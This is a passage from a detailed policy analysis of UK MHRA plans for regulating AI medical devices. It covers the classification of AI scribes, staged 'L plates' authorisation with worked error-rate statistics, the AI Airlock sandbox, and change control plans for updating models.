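That would be hard to achieve under current device law, and it would have a drawback, since the chatbot might have told the woman to see a doctor promptly. A law based on actual use instead of stated purpose could cover these products, but it could also turn almost every general chatbot and some search engines into medical devices. A middle course might take account of uses that a company knows are common and does little to prevent. In its scribe guidance, the MHRA already tells manufacturers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from a product's design and presentation, which could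 be a starting point.

### What the Commission proposed

The Commission recommended updating the definition of a medical device to clarify when software and AI products fall under the law. According to HTN, it also recommended a classification system that considers a device's clinical risk and lifecycle, deals with the "known limitations" of self-declared Class I, and treats low-risk devices proportionately.

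Classification by clinical risk would start with what happens to a patient when the product is wrong. A tool that suggests diagnoses for a persistent cough would therefore rank above one that suggests remedies for mild hay fever, even if both use the same model. The role of the product's lifecycle is more open to interpretation. A product that changes every month might face more demanding duties than an otherwise identical one that stays the same, or a company might have to reconsider a product's class as it gained functions.

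Parts of this programme predate the Commission. *UK MHRA expects to up-classify some AI device software* (McCarty, 2024) reported that the agency expected to move some AI products into higher classes. *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes the same plan to move products up from Class I. The MHRA records that, after an earlier consultation, the government said it would define software in the regulations as "A set of instructions that processes input data and creates output data". That definition covers spreadsheets as well as cancer detectors, so it would not help anyone decide which software is medical, the more difficult question that the Commission's proposal addresses.

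The package combines a general move to higher classes with a promised lighter approach for low-risk products. Manufacturers of some products now in Class I would face outside checks for the first time, while others might keep their present duties or have fewer.

### Too little regulation or too much

The trade body techUK worries about "over-classification", in which the law treats low-risk AI as a medical device. In its submission to the call for evidence, it asked for clearer rules for low-risk uses and for fewer cases where general-purpose AI is regulated by accident. It proposed two routes to market, a fast track for low-risk products and a full assessment for riskier ones. Lighter rules would benefit its members, but they might also benefit patients and doctors who would otherwise wait a long time for a harmless tool.

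The worry is reasonable for the plain scribe. If the law put every summarising tool in Class IIa, each supplier would need a certificate from an approved body, and even a small improvement in handling regional accents could require further assessment. GPs would wait longer for help with paperwork, and some might paste their notes into a general chatbot with fewer safeguards than a purpose-built product.

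The plain scribe can still cause harm. If it leaves the penicillin rash out of the note and the busy GP does not notice, a colleague who later relies on the note could prescribe penicillin. Airlock delegates also used allergies to show that the seriousness of a summarising error depends on the information affected. They added that even a low error rate can affect many people. If a scribe made one serious error that escaped review in every 20,000 notes, 10 million consultations would produce 500 such errors. Because the scribe is outside device law, that law would not require its maker to look for the pattern.

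The argument about over-classification is much weaker for the scribe that suggests diagnoses. If it lists a chest infection and omits cancer, the GP may delay an urgent referral. An independent reviewer should examine how often that happens before the product goes on sale, but self-declaration does not require this.

Under-regulation is mainly a risk for products that influence diagnosis but sit in Class I, while over-regulation is the greater risk for tools that only handle documents. The Commission's proposals could address both, but a light route for low-risk devices would not cover an AI scribe that is not a device. Either the new definition would have to include it, or something other than device law would have to make its errors visible.

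Airlock delegates favoured the second option and proposed a light mechanism that would make all products used in healthcare visible to a regulator without requiring the full quality system under device law. They also suggested that companies whose products are near the boundary publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why their product is not a device and how they prevent it from acquiring medical functions. The MHRA could not enforce such statements under its present powers, but a hospital could ask for one before buying. The MHRA's summary of the call for evidence also says that governance, oversight or training might deal with some problems better than national regulation. For the missing allergy, a well-designed review screen and regular checks of a sample of notes would probably help more than certifying the product.

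### The same scribes in the EU and the United States

In 2017 the EU replaced its 1993 directive with a regulation that applies in Northern Ireland and includes a classification rule for software, Rule 11. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa under this rule, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The scribe that suggests diagnoses would therefore be in at least Class IIa, and its maker could not place it in Class I by arguing that the suggestions were not "decisive". The EU rule is closer than current British law to what the Commission wants because it takes account of how serious the possible harm is, but it is less helpful to companies hoping for lighter regulation.

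American law gives more weight to whether the doctor can check the software's reasoning. HIT Consultant (2025) summarises four conditions that clinical support software must meet to stay outside device regulation. The software must not analyse images or signals, must use existing medical information, must support the clinician's decision without replacing it, and must let the clinician understand and review its recommendations independently. A scribe that explained why a patient's weight loss pointed to cancer would have a better chance of staying outside the rules than one that only listed possible diagnoses. Under the MHRA's guidance, a scribe that suggests diagnoses is a device whether or not it explains them.

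The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not expect makers of low-risk products that are technically devices to apply for review or register them, a policy it calls enforcement discretion (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). This spares companies work but leaves the FDA with even less information than the MHRA gets from a Class I registration. If the UK copied the policy for low-risk AI, it would worsen the lack of knowledge that the Commission complained about. Officials from both countries discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

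### The 2027 consultation

When the government accepted the recommendations, it said the MHRA would begin consulting in 2027 on how to qualify and classify AI-enabled devices. The MHRA described this as the Commission's first recommendation. Starting there makes sense because a company cannot know which of the other new duties will apply to its product until it knows whether the product is a device and in which class.

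A consultation does not change the law, so the 1993 classification rules will still apply while it runs. It could help scribe makers most by replacing "direct diagnosis" with a test that two companies with similar products would answer the same way. It will also need to address products already on sale. If the more ambitious scribe moved from Class I to Class IIa, GPs might already depend on it, and the MHRA would have to decide whether they could keep using it while its maker applied for a certificate.

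## Staged authorisation, the "L plates" proposal

Under British device law, a company with an AI product above the lowest risk class generally needs an approved body's certificate to use it on patients outside a clinical study. Once the product is certified, the company can sell it to every hospital in Great Britain. The Commission recommended an intermediate step called staged authorisation. A few NHS organisations would use a new product under close supervision, and the permission would widen as evidence of its safety accumulated. The MHRA compared this to the L plates that learner drivers in Britain must display on their cars.

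The government accepted all 44 recommendations, including this one, but the commitment in the MHRA's October announcement is only to "exploring" staged authorisation. No such pathway exists yet, and the MHRA still has to decide how most of it would work.

### The proposed pathway

The table sets the Commission's proposals, as the MHRA and HTN describe them, beside the decisions that remain.

| Step | What the Commission proposed | What the MHRA still has to settle |
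|---|---|---|
| Entry | The pathway is for new AI models | Which products and risk classes qualify, and after how much testing |
| Sites | Routes include partnerships with providers that can show enough AI readiness | How many sites, how varied, and who judges their readiness |
| Supervision | Close supervision, tight guardrails and extra risk controls | Who checks which outputs, and how often |
| Evidence | The product demonstrates safety and performance in real use | How many cases, how long a follow-up, and what counts as a serious error |
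| Progress | Success leads to "fuller authorisation" | The pass mark, and who applies it |

The Commission and the government describe eligibility differently. The Commission's proposal concerns "new AI models", while the government refers to "promising AI tools". A large language model can be used in dozens of products with different intended purposes, and device law applies to each product separately. Permission for a model would therefore mean little without a specified purpose. The MHRA will probably ask companies to apply with one product and one purpose. It would also need a test of what is "promising", because it could not rely on applicants' own claims.

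The Commission also recommended that the MHRA consider regulating AI devices by function, according to Robinson (2026) in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*. The MHRA could then stage authorisation separately for each function. For example, a hospital might have full permission to use a product to prioritise urgent scans, but only provisional permission to use it to write reports.

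It is also unclear who would grant the permission. If the MHRA did so itself, instead of leaving the decision to approved bodies, it would need more staff. The permission would presumably not extend to Northern Ireland, where EU device law applies.

Supervision needs funding because a doctor who checks the software's work has less time for other patients. In *Regulating Medical AI Like Learner Drivers*, Yesil (2026) argued that continuous monitoring moves the burden from developers to hospitals, and that busy clinical teams cannot realistically watch for small falls in performance without dedicated funding. He warned that useful tools could get stuck at the provisional stage. The post is a short opinion piece by a doctor who runs a health AI company, but its concern about staff time is reasonable.

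Companies could pay instead. The UK's Early Access to Medicines Scheme lets some seriously ill patients have a medicine before the MHRA has licensed it, and the manufacturer supplies it free. Under a similar rule for AI, hospitals would not pay for the software but would still have to pay for the doctors' time. The rule would also favour large companies, which can more easily go without revenue while they wait.

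Hospitals' duty to inform patients depends partly on whether supervised use counts as research or ordinary care. Research of this kind normally needs an ethics committee's approval and often the patient's consent, whereas hospitals routinely introduce new equipment without asking each patient for consent. HRA (2026) told the Commission that people needed greater clarity about when work with AI counts as research. Staged authorisation makes the question harder because it is care that is also intended to gather evidence.

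A provisional permission also needs rules for ending it. New drivers in Great Britain know beforehand that they will lose their licence if they reach six penalty points within two years of passing the test. The MHRA would need to decide which events pause a product's use, who can order the pause, and how quickly hospitals must act. Hospitals would need a plan for working without the product, since a radiology department that left a post vacant because software was doing part of the work cannot fill it immediately.

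### A chest X-ray tool under supervision

Suppose a company has built software that reads chest X-rays and marks each one "normal" or "needs attention". It performed well on 20,000 old X-rays. The company eventually wants the software to issue reports on normal X-rays by itself, so that radiologists can concentrate on the other patients. The illustrative stages below fit the Commission's outline but are not its own.

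1. Three hospitals run the software silently on X-rays of adults. Radiologists write their own reports before they see its answers.
2. Radiologists see the software's answer while they work, but they still read every X-ray and sign every report.
3. The software issues normal reports itself, and a radiologist checks each of them within 24 hours.
4. Radiologists check only a random sample, and the company can sell the product to other hospitals.

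During the silent period, the software's mistakes harm nobody, but patients don't benefit from it either. Once radiologists can see its answers, they may accept a wrong one that they would not have reached alone. Once the software issues reports, an emergency department could send a man home with a collapsed lung that the software missed, and have to call him back the next day. When radiologists check only a sample of reports, a mistake outside the sample may go unnoticed until the patient returns, more seriously ill.

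Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quotes an executive at Accurx, which sells an AI scribe, as saying that the company reviews a random sample of notes every month and that clinicians sign off every note. Reviewing a random sample is a sensible way to catch common errors but a poor way to catch rare ones. If a company reviewed 300 notes a month, it would find an error that occurs once in 20,000 notes about once every five and a half years.

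The three hospitals would have to agree in advance what a serious error is. One reasonable definition is a "normal" result for a patient whose X-ray shows something that needs prompt treatment, such as a collapsed lung or a probable cancer. For most conditions, the hospitals could compare the software's results with radiologists' reports. But radiologists miss some cancers too, so the hospitals would also have to check patients' records after perhaps a year to see who had since been diagnosed.

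### How much a clean record proves

If the software reads 300 X-rays without a serious error, its true error rate could still be well above zero, because a fairly rare error may not have come up. Under the *rule of three*, a statistical shortcut, the upper limit of the 95% confidence range for the error rate is about 3/*n* after *n* cases with no errors.

The rule follows from a calculation. If the software makes a serious error with probability *p* in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* cases without a serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Software with a true serious error rate above 1% would therefore complete 300 cases without a serious error less than 5% of the time.

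| Cases with no serious error | Error rates above this are unlikely | Errors per 100,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The same record is much less reassuring about cancer, because only X-rays of patients who have cancer can show whether the software misses it. If 1% of patients have a cancer that is visible on the X-ray, 3,000 X-rays will include about 30 of them. Software that found all 30 could still be missing nearly 10% of cancers. To bring that figure down to 1%, the hospitals would need about 300 patients with cancer, and so about 30,000 X-rays. Three hospitals that took 300 chest X-rays a day between them would need 100 days, plus the year of follow-up. They could go faster by adding old X-rays of known cancers, but those would not show how the software and the staff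 work together.

The calculation applies separately to each group of patients. If one patient in ten belongs to a particular ethnic group, 3,000 cases without an error include only 300 from that group, so the error rate for them could still be as high as 1%. In the foreword to the final report, which the MHRA published, Denniston and Hughes wrote that people want to know how AI will affect everyone, not only the majority. Finding that out for smaller groups would require a longer supervised stage or more hospitals in it.

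A single error need not end the trial. One error in 300 cases raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and one in 3,000 raises it from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Requiring a perfect record would probably be a mistake, because it would give the company and the hospital a strong reason to argue that an error was not really serious.

All these figures also depend on somebody noticing the errors, on later patients resembling the early ones, and on the software staying the same.

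### How far the learner-driver comparison holds

The learner-driver comparison explains well why anyone would allow an unproven product to be used with patients, since people can only show that they can drive by driving. It fits less well for the supervisor, the test and what happens afterwards.

A driving instructor watches the road throughout the lesson, sees mistakes as they happen, and usually has a second brake pedal. A radiologist, by contrast, can be sure of spotting the software's mistakes only by reading the whole X-ray afresh, which saves no time. Radiologists may also come to trust the software too much. The MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026), which summarises lessons from the AI Airlock programme, warns that this automation bias may grow as a device proves reliable.

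An arrangement that looks safe could become considerably more dangerous if radiologists grow less attentive, even if the software doesn't change. Suppose the software makes one serious error in every 500 X-rays. If radiologists catch 90% of the errors at first, one in 5,000 patients receives a wrong result. If they catch only 60% a year later, the figure is one in 1,250, four times as many. Measuring the software's own accuracy would not reveal this. The hospital could test the radiologists' attention by slipping in X-rays with known errors, much as airports insert images of fake weapons to test baggage screeners.

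A company can retrain its software after it passes, whereas a driver is much the same the day after the test. The MHRA found in the same programme that products built on large language models can also change their behaviour significantly without a deliberate design change. A record of 3,000 clean cases therefore applies only to the version that handled them. The Commission recommended version control for AI devices in use, as Robinson reports, and hospitals would need it to know which version they were supervising. The rules for approving updates determine how much must be proved again for a new version.

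Learners may also retake the test as often as they like. That is harmless enough for driving, but it would be a bad rule for AI if the pass mark were an error-free run of cases. Software with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. With ten separate attempts, its chance of passing at least once would rise to about 40%, so the MHRA would need to count the failed attempts too.

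The largest difference may be scale. A learner who passes drives one car, but a company whose software passes could install it in a hundred hospitals within weeks, with the same weaknesses in all of them. Two radiologists tend to make different mistakes, so one often catches what the other missed, but a second copy of the software would miss the same things as the first.

A trainee doctor is perhaps a better comparison, and Yesil uses it as well. Trainees gain independence task by task over several years, and even consultants have to renew their licence to practise, normally every five years. The Commission seems to have intended something similar for more capable systems. According to HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*, it proposed that oversight of AI able to make autonomous decisions should "mirror" the assessment of healthcare professionals. Still,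 trainees can usually tell when a task is beyond them and will ask for help, whereas AI software may give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one.

### Early permission for medicines, and when to relax supervision

Medicines regulators have long granted early permission. The MHRA can give a *conditional marketing authorisation* to a medicine that meets an unmet medical need, if its benefits appear to outweigh its risks and the company is likely to produce fuller evidence soon. The authorisation lasts for one year, and the company must apply to renew it and complete the studies the MHRA has specified. The unmet-need test and the expiry date would both be worth copying for AI. The test would allow the MHRA to turn away a product that does the same job as several certified ones. The expiry date would make the company, not the regulator, responsible for avoiding delay.

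Withdrawing a medicine can also be slow. In 2011 the US FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, an injection intended to prevent premature birth. A larger trial, reported in 2019, found that it did not work, but the manufacturer contested the findings, and the FDA withdrew its approval only in April 2023. Evidence about AI can come faster, because a hospital can collect thousands of X-ray results in weeks, while a trial of a medicine may take years. But faster evidence helps patients only if the regulator can act on it quickly, and a company that sells AI would have as much reason as Makena's manufacturer to resist withdrawal.

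The MHRA would also have to decide when to relax the supervision of an AI product. For example, if an AI prescribed acne treatments, a doctor might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions after it had made them for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. The AI could choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which is probably the kind of limit the Commission meant by guardrails.

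By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without a serious error could still mean an error rate as high as 3%, and 500 could mean a rate as high as 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, where a poor choice usually means irritated skin and another appointment. For the X-ray software, 500 cases would be far too few, because only about five would show cancer, and software that found all five could still be missing up to 45% of cancers. The MHRA could therefore use the same kind of stages for both products, but with different thresholds. These would have to depend on how rare and how serious the possible harm is, and on how many errors the reviewers had found as well as how many patients they had seen.

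### AI Airlock, the MHRA's sandbox

The Commission separately recommended wider use of regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised programmes in which developers and regulators test how rules should apply to real products. A sandbox mainly produces advice about the rules, and a company can complete one without gaining permission to sell anything. Staged authorisation would involve patients from the start and end with a decision about one product.

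A sandbox need not involve patients. NHS England used invented data and pre-trained models when it brought a text-summarising tool to AI Airlock, the MHRA's sandbox for AI devices. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) explains that the team wanted to know which changes a manufacturer could plan in advance, such as replacing the language model with a newer one. The exercise could test whether such a plan was workable, but not whether the tool was safe on a ward.

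The MHRA launched AI Airlock in 2024 and chose five technologies for the pilot that December. HTN reported that the pilot was due to run until spring 2025. Phase 2 ran from April 2025 to March 2026, with seven products from 51 applicants. The products included note-taking software and tools for diagnosing cancer, detecting rare eye diseases and managing obesity. TORTUS, which makes the scribe, and Numan, which makes the health coach, took part in this phase. The programme looked at how to keep a generative product within its intended purpose, manage updates and monitoring, and evaluate AI used in laboratory tests on samples such as blood or tissue.

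The MHRA concluded from Phase 2 that controlled tests often cannot reproduce how a product performs in real use, which strongly supports having a supervised stage. But it found that human review may weaken over time, which is a reason not to rely on supervision alone. The programme also found that a statistically significant result may have little clinical importance. For example, X-ray software could become measurably better at finding tiny harmless scars without benefiting any patient.

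The health department is providing £1.2 million a year for Phase 3 of AI Airlock from 2026 to 2029, or £3.6 million in total. If the programme again took seven products a year, that would be about £170,000 for each, including running costs. AI Airlock turned away 44 applicants in Phase 2. It can examine a few difficult cases closely, but it could not supervise every new AI product in the NHS.

The MHRA opened applications for Phase 3 on 6 October 2026, the day the government accepted the recommendations. The phase's themes are surveillance after sale and regulation through a product's lifecycle. The MHRA planned to select the first developers in November, but it does not appear to have named them by early December. Staged authorisation is not an announced theme, but a supervised stage would depend on many of the same monitoring methods. What the MHRA learns in Phase 3 should therefore be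 useful if it designs a pathway.

The MHRA is also creating sandboxes in other fields. Its *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) announced one for digital mental health technologies, launched on 23 November. Business Quarter's *MHRA opens mental health AI testing programme* (2026) reports that the MHRA runs it with NICE and that developers can already apply. Involving NICE could help because a company needs evidence that its product is useful as well as safe, and it could plan one study to provide both.

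Another sandbox would cover AI that predicts whether medicines are safe. Business Quarter's *MHRA probes AI use in medicines safety* (2026) reports that the MHRA is collecting evidence until 22 December before it designs the programme. This work concerns drug development more than patient care, and it began before the government responded to the Commission, so it is only loosely connected to the recommendation.

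### Earlier access and the patients who go first

People routinely accept some risk in exchange for benefits. Discussing regulation in *The future regulation of AI in healthcare*, Denniston observed that in normal life "we do not try to live in 'absolute safety'". Delay also harms patients. If the X-ray software helped radiologists find one extra cancer in every 2,000 X-rays, a group of hospitals that took 200,000 X-rays a year would miss 100 more cancers each year it waited.

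That calculation assumes the benefit that the supervised stage is meant to test. Before the stage begins, nobody knows whether the software finds one extra cancer in 2,000 X-rays or none. A better argument for early use is that some of the evidence can only come from using the software, as the MHRA found in AI Airlock. But a conventional clinical study could also supply that evidence, with an ethics committee and clear rules on consent, so the MHRA will have to explain what staged authorisation adds. The likely answer is that it would be larger and quicker to start than a study, and would lead directly to a decision on wider use.

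For some products, a supervised stage would be stricter than current practice. A company that declares its software Class I can sell it everywhere at once. AI scribes, many of which are outside device law, show how fast health software can spread. Robinson reports that one purchasing deal in the Midlands will take Heidi's scribe to 1,239 GP practices and more than 70,000 clinicians in 15 NHS trusts. If the new classification rules moved riskier software out of Class I, staged authorisation could slow its spread while doctors learned what it got wrong.

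The objection is that the first patients bear risks mainly for the benefit of later patients and the company. Being first means that no other country has had time to find a new model's faults, though the MHRA presents "world-first access" as an advantage for people in the UK. In their foreword, Denniston and Hughes wrote that the system should keep out technologies that are "not yet ready". A product with provisional permission is, in a sense, not yet ready, so the case for letting it in depends on whether it is actually supervised.

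The hospitals best able to show AI readiness will probably be large teaching hospitals with modern scanners and plenty of specialists. They are the safest places to start, but good results there may not predict how a tool will perform in a small hospital with older machines and no radiologist at night. Yesil similarly warns of tools that work well in a rich academic centre and fail in a rural clinic. Before granting full authorisation, the MHRA could require a company to repeat part of the supervised stage in a few less well-equipped hospitals, with somebody else paying for the extra staff. Otherwise the tool's first test in smaller hospitals would come after supervision had ended.

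## Updating an AI device after it is approved

Retraining can keep an AI model accurate as scanners, patients and medical advice change, but it can also introduce weaknesses that the approved body never saw. Regulators therefore must decide which updates need another assessment before a company can release them.

### How current law can keep an old model in use

For products that need an approved body, how British law treats a change depends on whether it is "significant". Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that the law has no formal way to distinguish a controlled, low-risk update from one that materially affects safety or performance. Software changes can therefore require recertification, so manufacturers delay updates.

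The rule works tolerably for a pacemaker whose maker redesigns the battery every few years, but less well for AI. For example, a company might learn in January that its software misses more tumours on images from a popular new scanner, and have a retrained version ready by February. If reassessment takes five months, hospitals with that scanner must stop using the software or keep using a version the company knows is worse. Such delays also give companies a reason to save up improvements for one large release, which is harder to test than several small ones because it is harder to tell which change caused a new error.

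Companies cannot always predict how an assessor will judge a change. Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* (2023) asked how the maker of a continuously trained model could be certain that a change was not significant. The law firm also warned that small changes to a model or its data might dramatically alter its outputs, so the size of a technical change is a poor guide to its effect on patients.

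### Approving changes in advance

According to HTN, the Commission wanted the MHRA to provide clear ways for companies to manage changes and get them authorised before making them. The approved body would examine a company's procedure for making and testing an update before the company made it. The company could then release the update without another full assessment if it followed the procedure and the update passed the tests.

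The main tool for updating an approved AI device is the predetermined change control plan, which the commissioners discussed in March. It was already on its way into law before they reported. On 8 May 2026 the MHRA published draft regulations for devices entering the British market (MHRA, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026) explains that plans would be optional, but a company using one would have to get it approved by an approved body and include it in the product's technical documentation before making any of the changes. The law firm expected the government to adopt the regulations in December 2026 and bring them into force in June 2027, if Parliament agreed.

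Change plans may apply to fewer products than their prominence suggests. A company with Class I software can already update it without asking an approved body, and Latham & Watkins notes that most medical software would stay in Class I under the draft. Change plans would matter much more if the MHRA's later work on classification moved riskier software into higher classes. The EU's CE mark also limits their reach. The law firm DAC Beachcroft describes it as the main route to the British market for over 90% of devices. A company that relies on a CE mark would presumably still have to follow EU rules on changes, whatever a British approved body had agreed.

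### What goes into a change plan

Templeman-Coleman, whose NHS England team tried out a plan on a text summariser, says such a plan has three elements: the changes a company may make, how it will make them safely, and an assessment of their impact. AI Airlock examined the details at a workshop on 11 February 2026. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records the views of delegates from industry, the NHS, universities and regulators, and is not MHRA policy.

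The company first lists the *permitted changes*. Delegates thought that adding training data from the kinds of patients already covered could count as routine, as could small refinements to the instructions that a product gives a language model. The list has to be specific, because an entry such as "improve performance" would cover almost anything. An approved body could check an entry such as "retrain up to four times a year on photographs of adults from the same cameras".

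The company next sets the *test method*, choosing its test data and measures before it trains the new version. For software that checks moles, the data might be photographs with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses that the company has kept out of training. For a generative summariser, delegates suggested measuring how often it invents facts, omits relevant ones or gives them the wrong emphasis. A second AI system could grade the summaries quickly, but it might miss the same kinds of error that the first one makes.

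*Acceptance limits* are the minimum results that a new version must achieve. The company should set them before it sees any results, because it will be tempted to find reasons to dismiss a disappointing one.

The plan also needs conditions for *rollback*, which means returning to an earlier version, switching to another AI version or doing without AI. Delegates doubted that hospitals could always do without AI, since they come to depend on electronic systems and reorganise their staff around them. They wanted the company's surveillance of the product to take account of any rollback made for safety reasons.

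The last part is *notice to users*. Delegates asked the MHRA to specify which updates should trigger an automatic message, especially those that affect a product's outputs, thresholds or interpretation, or how people work with it. For example, if a new version flags 30 moles in every 100 instead of 20, a GP who does not know about the update may conclude that the software is faulty and start to ignore it. Even a small change to the screen can matter, such as a shifted decimal point, which was one of the delegates' examples.

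Monitoring could detect a fall in performance that prompts a planned update, and would then show whether the update had worked. Delegates thought that a company should not make a change under a plan if it could not adequately monitor the effects.

### Changes outside a plan

A company could not use a plan to change a product's intended purpose or move it into a higher risk class. Delegates agreed that extending a product from adults to children would probably need reassessment, and most thought the same about offering a professional tool to the public. Reducing human oversight was also likely to count as a significant change, though they could not say exactly when. A plan is generally not meant for responding to device failures or to problems that begin in a hospital's own computer systems.

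A vague intended purpose weakens all these boundaries. If a company described its product as suitable for "all patients", it can argue that any new group was included from the start.

Some updates are hard to classify even with careful wording. Eye2Gene, a research tool, analyses retinal scans and genetic data to help identify inherited eye diseases. Scientists keep finding new genes that cause these diseases, and delegates could not settle whether adding one would be a planned improvement or a new use. They agreed that the product would need reassessment if the plan had not listed the gene or the company lacked adequate evidence before sale. The company might also ask the approved body to amend the plan, which would probably be quicker than reassessing the whole product.

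### A retrained model that fails in one group

The mole-checking software, which its maker retrained mostly on photographs of pale skin, is an example of how the limits might work. Suppose the company tests both versions on the same photographs, which include 1,000 melanomas, 900 on lighter skin and 100 on darker skin. *Sensitivity* is the share of melanomas the software finds. All figures are invented.

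| Measure | Limit in the plan | Current version | Retrained version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all patients | At least 88% | 89.5% (895 of 1,000) | 92.4% (924 of 1,000) | Pass |
| Sensitivity, lighter skin | At least 88% | 90% (810 of 900) | 94% (846 of 900) | Pass |
| Sensitivity, darker skin | At least 82% | 85% (85 of 100) | 78% (78 of 100) | Fail |
| Harmless moles correctly cleared | At least 78% | 80% | 81% | Pass |

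The new version must meet every limit, so the company cannot release it under the plan. The limit on harmless moles exists because software could achieve perfect sensitivity by flagging every mole.

The retrained version found 36 more melanomas on lighter skin and seven fewer on darker skin, so refusing the update means giving up a net gain of 29. But releasing it would lead to later diagnoses for people with darker skin, and the company can probably avoid that trade-off by adding more photographs of darker skin and training again. The case for refusal is weaker if retraining would take a year instead of a month. The company could then ask the approved body to consider the new version separately, perhaps for lighter skin only, but that would change the intended population and fall outside the plan.

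The result is uncertain because the test included only 100 melanomas on darker skin. The new version found 78 of them, which gives a 95% confidence range of about 69% to 85% for its true sensitivity, so it might meet the limit. The range for the current version is about 77% to 91%, so it might fall below the limit. The company would need about 600 melanomas on darker skin to be reasonably sure that software scoring 85% was really above 82%. The plan therefore has to specify the number of cases for each group as well as the pass mark. An approved body should also ask why the limit is lower for darker skin, since a plan that only preserves the current version's results would also preserve its inequality.

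DeepX AI, which makes a tool for assessing suspicious skin lesions in pharmacies, told the workshop that reliable performance across groups may require ten times as much data as the UK can supply. Photographs from abroad or artificial images could fill the gap, but regulators have not decided whether to accept them, and artificial images can amplify existing bias. Delegates supported, in principle, plans that included an agreed way of retraining a model to correct poor performance in one group.

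### Small changes, familiar tests and new suppliers' models

Several updates that are each harmless can together cause harm. If a plan allowed each new version to lose one percentage point of sensitivity compared with the version before it, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 82% over eight updates, and every update would pass. The company can prevent this by comparing each version with the one that the approved body originally assessed. Changes to the wording or prominence of the software's advice could also gradually make GPs less likely to exercise their own judgement. Delegates wanted companies to track the combined effect of updates, and they wanted plans to define when that effect required reassessment, but they were unsure where to set the threshold. Requiring a full review after a fixed number of updates would be crude but easy to enforce.

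Tests also lose value with repeated use. After the failure above, the company could study the 22 melanomas that its new version missed, adjust the model until it found most of them, and pass the same test without the model doing any better on new patients. An independent body could hold the test photographs and give the company only the overall scores, though even those would help a company that took the test often enough. Fresh photographs would be safer and would also reflect more recent cameras and patients. The workshop delegates pointed out that replacing test data changes the standard a company measures its product against. Testing the old and new versions of the model on both sets of photographs would largely solve that problem.

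The hardest problem may arise when a supplier changes the general-purpose model inside another company's medical product. Delegates thought that a swap like the one NHS England's team had considered, from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4.6, would usually fall outside a plan, because a new model can affect everything the product does. But suppliers also retire old models. If a supplier gave six months' notice and reassessment took nine, the company would have no approved version to offer for three months, because it could not go back to the retired model.

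The most useful protection is probably for a company to get its supplier to keep one version unchanged and available for a set period, though a small company may lack the bargaining power. For a narrow task such as summarising discharge notes, an approved body could also allow a model swap under a plan if clinicians first compared the old and new models on a large set of records. Excluding every swap could push companies to choose the models that will be available longest, even if others are safer.

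### American practice and international principles

The United States is further ahead. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise change plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices two years later. The FDA expects a company to describe its planned changes, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make changes that comply with it without submitting a new application. The FDA reviews these plans itself, whereas in Great Britain several approved bodies would do so and might set different limits for similar products.

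The draft British regulations would also let companies use American, Canadian or Australian authorisation to enter the British market, probably from 2028. The MHRA will need to decide whether an update that the FDA authorised in advance is also acceptable in Great Britain.

The MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, written with the FDA and Health Canada, sets out five principles that the three regulators agreed on in October 2023. Plans should have clear limits, reflect risk, be based on evidence, be transparent and take account of a product's whole life. Taylor Wessing points out that these are principles, not laws. They would support refusing the mole-checking update, but they do not set a sensitivity limit or a minimum number of test cases.

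A wider group of regulators, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), has since drafted advice on managing AI devices from design to retirement. Its *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (draft, 7 April 2026) describes eight steps in a device's life. The forum wants manufacturers to be able to trace which data and model version they used, and it lists changes to third-party general-purpose models among the risks they should manage. It presents the document as neither regulation nor guidance, and accepts that generative and adaptive models may need more than the document covers.

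### The MHRA's promised guidance

When the government accepted the Commission's recommendations in October, the MHRA promised that by December 2026 it would publish draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices. As of early December, it does not appear to have done so. The agency has missed a similar target before. When it announced the joint principles, it said its own guidance on change plans would follow in 2024, but after the February 2026 workshop it still described its guidance as high-level and not yet in practical use.

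Workshop delegates asked for templates, worked examples and clearer expectations about test data. Companies would probably benefit most from firm guidance on replacing a supplier's model, because they have to choose the supplier long before they need to replace the model. Guidance would not give change plans legal force, even if it were published soon. Until the new regulations take effect, a company can write a plan but has no formal right to use it to skip reassessment.

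## Monitoring devices in use and enforcing the rules

A change plan is useful only if the manufacturer finds out that its product needs changing. Manufacturers in Great Britain must already by law look for problems after sale. The Commission wanted them to look more often and report more of what they find, and wanted the MHRA to have stronger powers over manufacturers that do not.

Tallon has said that the MHRA wants to replace one high barrier to the market with a series of proportionate hurdles and "a much greater onus on post-market monitoring and surveillance", according to RAPS's *MHRA's Tallon says agency wants risk proportionate*. If the MHRA lowered the barrier before the monitoring worked, patients would have less protection than they have today.

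### What the law already requires

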